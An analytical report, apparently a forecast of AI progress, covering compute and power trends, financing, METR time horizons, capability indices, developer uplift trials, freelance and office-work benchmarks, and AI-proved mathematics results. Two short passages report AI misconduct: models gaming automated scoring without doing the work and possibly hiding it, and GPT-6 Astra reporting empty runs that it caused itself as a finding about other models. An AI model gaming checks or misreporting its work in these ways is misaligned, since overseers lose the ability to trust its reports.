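On current trends, the largest training runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of nearly one gigawatt. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it would reach 4 gigawatts in mid-2028 and 16 in early 2030. Developers can also spread a run over several sites. Bengio and colleagues expect American power supplies to support runs of about 10 gigawatts by the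 end of the decade, which covers much of the 4-to-16-gigawatt range but not the top.

Plans for individual sites fall short of the trend in computing capacity. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would roughly quadruple over the same period. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most sites that could exceed Hyperion's capacity by then should already be under construction.

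Chip factories take even longer to build, usually three to five years. According to a March 2026 analysis from Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, were scarce in 2025. Even so, a study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that chip production could allow a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, while continuing the trend would require a run only 10,000 times the size. The study assumed that one company could obtain a large share of the world's AI chips.

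That assumption will become harder to meet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate, their share could rise from 20% to 80% in about five years. If the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, a more recent figure, their share would reach 80% in a little over three years, in early 2029. From then on, the two companies could not grow much faster than chip production.

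Text may run short sooner. Bengio and colleagues estimate the stock of high-quality public text at about 10^13 tokens, and some developers already train on nearly that much. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about four times that stock. The data needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times as many tokens. Under the LessWrong forecast, which accounts for this, the 2028 model would have less than a quarter of the data it could use.

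If text runs short, developers can repeat it, add images and video, or have models write new training data. Models usually learn less from a frame of video than from a paragraph of text, though. Model-written data works well where software can check it, as in mathematics. In subjects that are harder to check, such as strategic planning, uncorrected errors can build up as each generation of models trains on the previous one's output. A shortage of text is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it, with the slowest gains in work that is hard to check.

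### Who pays

According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still could not meet demand. Epoch AI expected all capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, about 3% of American GDP. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the build-out.

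Anthropic's securities filing in November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported that month. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that rate, meeting the commitments would take more than 22 years, but it would take about two and a half years if spending continued to quadruple every year, as it has recently. The commitments make sense only if Anthropic expects to keep growing very quickly.

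So far, lenders have been willing to share the risk of AI companies' spending on computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports nearly $50 billion of debt behind an infrastructure programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips that Anthropic will lease, and lent about $15 billion to build data centres. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Google gave similar support for the data centres.

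Lenders provided the remaining $4.5 billion of the chip debt without Broadcom's support, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the supported debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, and lenders' willingness to lend without a guarantee is good evidence for that. But the debt Epoch AI traced amounts to less than 6% of Anthropic's commitments. The guarantors also profit from selling the equipment, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt their sales just as they had to cover Anthropic's debts.

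### The case for a slowdown around 2030

Several sources of growth could run out at about the same time. Training runs can't get much longer after 2027, and the leading companies may have taken up most of the spare chips by about 2029. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year to maintain fourfold growth in the companies' computing power. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, more than 7% of the current world economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

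Slower growth in computing power would not stop progress. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips to those they already own, and each generation of chips would be better than the last. They could also train new models with the computing power they had. If AI sharply raised economic growth, companies could afford much larger investments, but for that to happen in time, AI would have to be very capable before the slowdown began.

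Better methods might also make up for scarcer chips. How much depends on two open questions: whether efficiency gains need larger training runs to show their full effect, and whether AI can speed up research without more computing power.

A slowdown in compute growth could affect timelines substantially. At fivefold annual growth, training compute increases a thousandfold in a little over four years. At 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of chip sales, it takes seven and a half years. If growth came only from better chips, at 1.49-fold a year, it would take about seventeen. Someone who thinks current AI mainly lacks scale should therefore expect generalist AI to be more likely to arrive in a given year before the slowdown than in one after it.

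## Trends in measured capability

Growth in effective compute doesn't show what models can do, so researchers also measure abilities directly and track them across model generations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Both measures have risen faster since 2024.

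### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make software for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

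METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and timed them. The attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average where one very slow attempt has little effect.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so METR has done little of it. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the task suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. Timing four people on one month-long task would take about 670 hours, more than a quarter of the time that went into the original suite.

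In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in METR's estimates of human task times matter. METR ignores failed attempts when estimating these times, although its professionals failed almost half the time on tasks longer than about a minute. Accounting for those failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow.

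ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would make the published growth rate too low. If METR's strongest people attempted the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter, and recent models less capable, than they really are.

Once the tasks have lengths, METR gives each model a set of tools and runs it several times on every task. Software scores each run as a success or a failure, so a model can sometimes cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work. METR detected many cases of this in its review of GPT-5, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It now uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people check before the scores are final. It has also rewritten or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. Undetected cheating inflates the horizons, and it would also inflate their growth rate if newer models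 are better at hiding it.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

p is the model's chance of completing a task, and t is the task's length. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure chooses h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives p = 80%.

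Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its results in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. A curve through those two points implies that the model has about a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task. The fivefold gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that both grew at almost the same rate.

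A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long agents spend on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. Their chance of success also varies among tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore fix only some of its failures.

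The human baseline is also someone new to the job. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a small set of fixes to METR's own code. If that ratio held for longer tasks, 16 hours of a contractor's work would take an engineer who already knew the code about one to three hours.

### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 could do tasks of about two seconds. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days. The table gives METR's later estimates. The estimates for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake in its calculations.

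| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

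On the expanded suite, the horizon doubled every 131 days between 2023 and January 2026, or a little over four months, with an uncertainty interval of 107 to 161 days. This is shorter than the seven-month estimate partly because the period starts later and partly because the tasks are different. With the old tasks, METR got 165 days for the same period. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Starting in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time further, to 89 days.

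The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses METR's data to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

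METR's published trend looks sound as a measure of ability on these tasks, even though models crossed the easy stretch during the period when horizons began to grow faster. When Nguyen and Fithian scored the models on general ability at the tasks, without converting the scores into human time, the results followed the trend almost exactly. The conversion into minutes is less reliable, especially for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

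The most serious problem with the 2026 figures is that METR's test suite was running out of tasks that the models failed. METR needs plenty of such tasks to locate the 50% point, and its longest task takes about 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated in March and did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. The top of that model's interval is more than 12 times the bottom, compared with about four times for GPT-5. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

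*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models on abilities that matter for AI research. METR published a new version of its time horizon plot in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

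A working week is close to the earlier trend. Starting from 16 hours in May and doubling every 131 days, that trend would reach about 43 hours by late November. The two suites contain different tasks, so the match may be partly luck, but the new results show no sign of a slowdown.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues defined a working month as 167 hours and projected that the 50% horizon would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Projecting from Mythos Preview gives an earlier date. Reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings from its 50% horizon of 16 hours, and 5.8 from its 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. The dates below count from May 2026.

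| Horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4 | 15 months (August 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
| 80% | 5.8 | 25 months (June 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |

The required reliability affects the timeline about as much as the pace does. At the faster pace, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds ten months.

The starting point affects these dates less than its wide interval suggests. At the faster pace, the 50% date moves to late 2027 if the horizon of Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours, and to the end of 2026 if it was 55 hours. Even if METR had overstated every horizon tenfold, the correction would add only 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower. Most of the uncertainty in these dates should come from whether growth will continue at the recent rate.

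*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, put recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power, but once its share is large, it can't grow much faster than their total computing power. The slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's results by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold a year.

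The past year also shows the risk of assuming too little progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is near the top of that range, though it was measured on a different suite.

Month-long tasks may also differ in how easily they can be divided among workers. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. Cotra wonders whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down at several weeks of work for a related reason. Companies routinely divide month-long projects among a team, which is hard to do with an hour of debugging. A group of agents might likewise finish such a project even if none of them could do it alone. In that case, the extrapolated dates would be too late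 for some kinds of work.

An AI system with a one-month time horizon would not necessarily be an automated coder. To replace its engineers, a company would need software that handled unclear requests, knew the company's code and failed less than half the time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's measure covers one kind of work and depends on timing people. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no human timings because it uses only models' scores on existing benchmarks. Its statistical method is similar to one used for some school exams. If two groups of pupils sit different papers that share some questions, an examiner can use the shared questions to put everyone on the same scale. The index similarly uses overlapping benchmarks to put models on one scale, estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Harder benchmarks can extend the scale as models master the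 easier ones.

Nguyen and Fithian note the drawback that the points don't correspond to anything outside the index. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). GPT-4 scored 126 at its release in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scored 162.

Epoch AI found that the best score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since the first ones came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A gain as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take 17 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower. It actually took 14 months, because the switch to reasoning also brought a one-off jump.

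Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a particular date, to each of four measures of capability. It then checked how well each curve, fitted only to earlier models, predicted the scores of later ones. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score). Using one line for reasoning models and a separate line for the others gave the best predictions overall.

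Several continuously accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well. The curves are similar for past data but would give very different dates if extended to 2030, so the data don't determine which one to extrapolate.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

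In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the speed-up in the index to April 2024, when the growth rate rose by 90%, and the speed-up in METR's time horizon to October 2024, when the growth rate rose by 40%. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model, so either the method can't date the change that precisely or something other than reasoning models had already begun to help. Epoch AI also mentions the growing use of reinforcement learning as a possible factor.

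*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 on the index is as large an improvement as going from 120 to 130. If it is smaller, some or all of the acceleration could be an artifact of the scale. The agreement between Epoch AI's index and METR's horizon is only partly reassuring, because they use related statistical methods and both draw heavily on programming.

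Lewis is right that these measures can't establish that AI is improving "twice as fast" in any absolute sense, but they do show that models are passing harder tests of particular kinds sooner than the earlier trend implied, which is still useful for forecasting. Hours of human work are also a meaningful unit outside the test, even if METR's conversion into hours is uneven.

Capability progress may have accelerated a second time since late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR reported the finding in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

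Epoch AI's public scores are too imprecise to confirm this. The record rose by less than one point between late April and early August 2026, while a rate of 14 points a year would have raised it by about four. But the top scores are uncertain by about three points either way, and stronger models came out in the autumn.

### How quickly benchmarks run out

Individual benchmarks no longer stay useful long enough to show a long-term trend. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1%.

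Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The 30-point difference between OpenAI's two results shows that scores depend on the surrounding software as well as the model.

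The change was rapid on either setup. The test was meant to reward learning something new, which sceptics had considered a weakness of language models. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, described the earlier GPT-6 Astra as "a meaningful step change" in solving novel environments and in how efficiently it learned to do so. The improvement therefore extended beyond programming and mathematics, though software can check success in a game as easily as it can check code.

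Once several models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it cannot distinguish between them, and a forecaster may mistake the flat scores for a halt in progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* describes this problem in a suite of 37 benchmarks that measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had saturated four of them. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten, and the curve that the researchers use to estimate a time horizon fitted the data less well.

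New tests help only if someone can build them fast enough. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) noted that its tasks, most of which took contractors eight hours or less, would need to be much longer. By the time METR published longer ones in November, the models' estimated time horizon had more than doubled.

### Work that is hard to check

METR's chart doesn't by itself show that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply that it does. Each task behind the chart is self-contained, has clear instructions and comes with a program that checks the result. Most office work lacks at least one of these features, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks that have all of them.

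Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem in their own suite by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether resources are limited. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but performance on both improved at a similar rate. If that pattern holds outside the suite, models are worse at messy work, but the gap isn't growing. However, even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison excludes the hardest cases.

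METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but the time horizons themselves varied widely in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do a week of programming might manage only minutes of some other job. In some fields, the measure hardly makes sense. Nguyen and Fithian cite work showing that the time people need for a task poorly predicts whether AI will succeed at it, both in video understanding and across a broad range of economic tasks.

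In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated 80% horizons with figures from work inside the companies and finds the extrapolations 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days, a constant gap of that size would put real work just under two years behind the benchmark. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer.

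METR's November update includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing what to test is close to the research taste that separates an automated AI researcher from an automated coder. The rapid growth in software time horizons is therefore stronger evidence that automated coders are near than that automated researchers are.

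## Trials on real work and research problems

Automatically scored tests don't show how much AI helps people do their jobs, so some researchers have measured uplift, which is how much more work a person gets done, or how much faster, with AI than without it. Others have asked professionals whether they would accept work that AI produced alone.

### Developers with and without AI

In the best-known uplift trial, AI made people slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took two hours each on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5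 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics specialists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning specialists had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

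The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for about five years. They lost more time on the issues they knew best. The trial is therefore good evidence about experts working on their own code with early 2025 tools, but not about beginners or new projects.

METR, which ran the trial, started another in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) published the results in February. Negative numbers in the table mean that AI saved time.

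| Developers | Trial began | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw data don't rule out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

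Withholding even a few tasks like that can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off some developers too. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task took. In its progress report that month, METR concluded that recent models cause "material acceleration", but that this kind of trial can no longer measure it reliably.

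The developers' reluctance to give up AI is only weak evidence that it helps them. Some participants in the first trial said the work took less effort with AI, so people may like a tool even if it doesn't save them time.

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but rely on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

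That gap gives a rough way to correct self-reported speed-ups. In the first trial, developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If people who report a threefold speed-up overestimate by the same factor, their real speed-up would be about twofold.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

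AI can solve much of a task and still slow an expert down, because someone has to find and fix the problems in its work. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often AI-written code has such problems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The benchmark runs automated tests on the AI's code to check whether it resolves the issue.

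Four maintainers, the people who decide which code their project accepts, reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code without knowing who or what had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. The adjustment was needed because they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had actually used. Some objections were about style, but in other cases the AI's code broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

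The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise the code after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. The benchmark scores also rose about ten percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but this finding is weak because it loses statistical significance when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

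Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to build maintainers' standards into the scoring. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing criteria that software or a language model could apply. Code that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and code that meets them all earns points for quality.

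One task asks the agent to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was correct, so the code would have passed an ordinary test, but the maintainer's criteria rule out this partial use of the function. If someone later changed the function, only the first line of the warning would change.

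At the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best scores, 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with more essential criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. The newest result is 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The two versions aren't directly comparable. A score of 49.1% combines passing with quality, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the code. Full marks may also be too high a standard for judging whether AI can replace a programmer. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project originally accepted, often because reviewers found subtle flaws in the original.

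### Paid work outside programming

OpenAI's *GDPval*, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and others in the same field compared the AI's output with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model tested at release, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons.

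A newer version of the test, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, rates models against each other on the Elo scale used in chess. Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. It doesn't show how close either model is to matching a professional.

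AI did far worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, which had launched about a month earlier. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as animated advertisements and architectural plans. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Three reviewers decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as being at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

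By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of this sixfold increase came from a better setup rather than better models. The original agents could spend up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. The newer agents also had more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. A business could use the same setup, so 15.8% is a fair measure of what AI could do.

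The kind of work tested probably explains most of the difference in results between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Many GDPval tasks produce a document or spreadsheet from complete instructions. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often require video, 3D models or a set of files that are consistent with each other. Estimates of the share of work that AI can do therefore depend heavily on which tasks are sampled. Both tests also leave out much of what makes jobs difficult, such as finding out what a client wants.

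Longer freelance projects were no harder for AI than short ones, so the results can't be converted into a time horizon. The Center for AI Safety notes, for example, that transcribing music is quick for a skilled person, but current models still can't do it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a smaller test on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

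The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 passed the threshold on one task, making an acceptable basic chart on most first attempts. Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it, so the 65% average doesn't include this success.

### Famous problems in mathematics

In the same months, AI solved problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

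∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The term (u·∇)u describes how the flow carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in ever smaller regions. The term νΔu describes how internal friction smooths the motion out. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians did not know whether friction always keeps a smooth flow smooth or whether the flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

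The institute accepts an answer in either direction, and an example of blow-up may include a smooth outside force. OpenAI proved that blow-up can happen with such a force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that software has checked it. If all the agents ran the whole time, that equals about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent.

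The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says prompts Buckmaster entered into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

This dispute matters for forecasting as well as credit, because choosing a promising method is a large part of research taste. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the method and the agents did the rest, which was still extraordinarily difficult. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can happen without outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described it that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

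*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, published in October by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refutes two standard assumptions about how fast algorithms can be. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. On 2 December, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Anthropic posted a five-page proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

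### What a checkable answer changes

If a mathematical proof is written in a formal language, software called a proof checker can test whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant, but they don't have to follow the whole argument to know that it is correct.

Cheap checking makes it affordable to be wrong most of the time. Suppose each agent has a chance p of finding a proof, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is:

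1 − (1 − p)^n

If each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a correct proof, and 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995%. The checker then identifies the correct proof. Real agents share many weaknesses, so their attempts are not independent, but running many of them still raises the chance of success. If the agents wrote 10,000 business plans instead, someone would have to work out which ones were good, and a judge who couldn't tell would do no better than picking one at random.

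A checker can also score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and AI is making more of mathematics checkable. Anthropic reports that its newest models translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a formal language in 30 hours.

The advantage extends to parts of computer science where software can measure how well a method works. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, in which researchers took 48 published papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution and asked agents to write something better. The agents had five hours and no internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28. But the human authors had already chosen a worthwhile problem and built the code around it.

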